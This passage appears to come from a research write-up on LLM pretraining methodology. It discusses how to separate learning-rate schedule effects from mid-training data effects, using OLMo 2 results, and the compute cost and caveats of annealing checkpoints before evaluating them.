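To separate the effects of lower learning rates and mid-training data, researchers could start four runs from one checkpoint and train each on the same number of tokens. Two runs would keep the learning rate constant, and two would lower it to zero. In each pair, one run would use the earlier pretraining data and the other would use the mid-training data. Researchers would then test all four resulting models on the same tasks in the same format.

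The OLMo 2 experiments come closest to this design. Each cell below gives the score on the multiple-choice tests, then the score on the GSM8K sample.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Rate not lowered | 69.6 and 28.5 (starting checkpoint) | – |
| Rate lowered to zero | 74.0 and 27.0 | 75.7 and 46.5 |

The starting checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for the first run because it lacks the extra 50 billion tokens, but after 4 trillion tokens that probably makes little difference. The missing run, with the new data at a constant learning rate, matters more, because without it we can't tell whether the gain from the new data depended on lowering the rate. If that run scored 40 on the GSM8K sample, for example, the new data would add 11.5 points at the constant rate and 19.5 at the lowered rate, so 8 points would depend on combining the new data with the lower rate.

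Bergsma and colleagues trained some of their models on new data at the full learning rate, but measured the results only after the rate had dropped. Kotha and Liang varied the length of the cooldown, but always lowered the rate to zero. The OPEN-SCI-REF models were trained at a constant rate on unchanging data, so they belong in the top-left cell of the table. Training them further on a mid-training mixture at the same rate would fill the empty cell.

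### Annealing each checkpoint before testing it

Researchers who want to know when a model acquires a skill can remove most of the effect of the learning rate schedule by annealing each checkpoint before they test it. They start a short side run from the checkpoint, lower the learning rate to zero and test the result, while the main run continues from the original checkpoint.

Shen, Li and colleagues (July 2026) used this method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 architecture on 200 billion tokens, 70% from mathematical web text and 30% from Olmo 3's mid-training data. They annealed the model on 5 billion tokens of the mid-training data at 14 checkpoints, from 10 to 200 billion tokens. They were studying how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning, but the method is also suited to studying when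 skills appear.

If each side run used 5 billion tokens, the 14 runs added 70 billion, or 35% of the main run. Doing a side run from each of a Pythia model's 154 checkpoints would take 770 billion tokens, more than twice as many as its original training used. A binary search over the checkpoints for one skill would need about eight side runs, or 40 billion tokens.

The model can also learn during annealing. A side run of five billion tokens adds 50% to the earliest checkpoint's training, but only 2.5% to the last one's. An early checkpoint's score may therefore depend heavily on the side run. Researchers could make each side run a fixed share of the training so far and use the main run's data, so that the text does not change along with the learning rate.

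Even a few side runs may take too much compute for large models. Ettinger and colleagues considered annealing at regular intervals feasible for a 7-billion-parameter model but too compute-intensive for their 32-billion-parameter one, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart instead. In the one-weight model, averaging four independent positions removes three quarters of the excess loss without extra training. But the four checkpoints span about 25 billion tokens, so we cannot use the average to tell when a skill appeared more precisely than that.

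Outsiders can anneal a model only if its developer releases checkpoints from before the cooldown. Kotha and Liang ask developers to publish these with the optimizer state, which holds the running averages that determine the size of each update. Without it, the annealing run has to rebuild the averages, and the restart may disturb the model just before the test.
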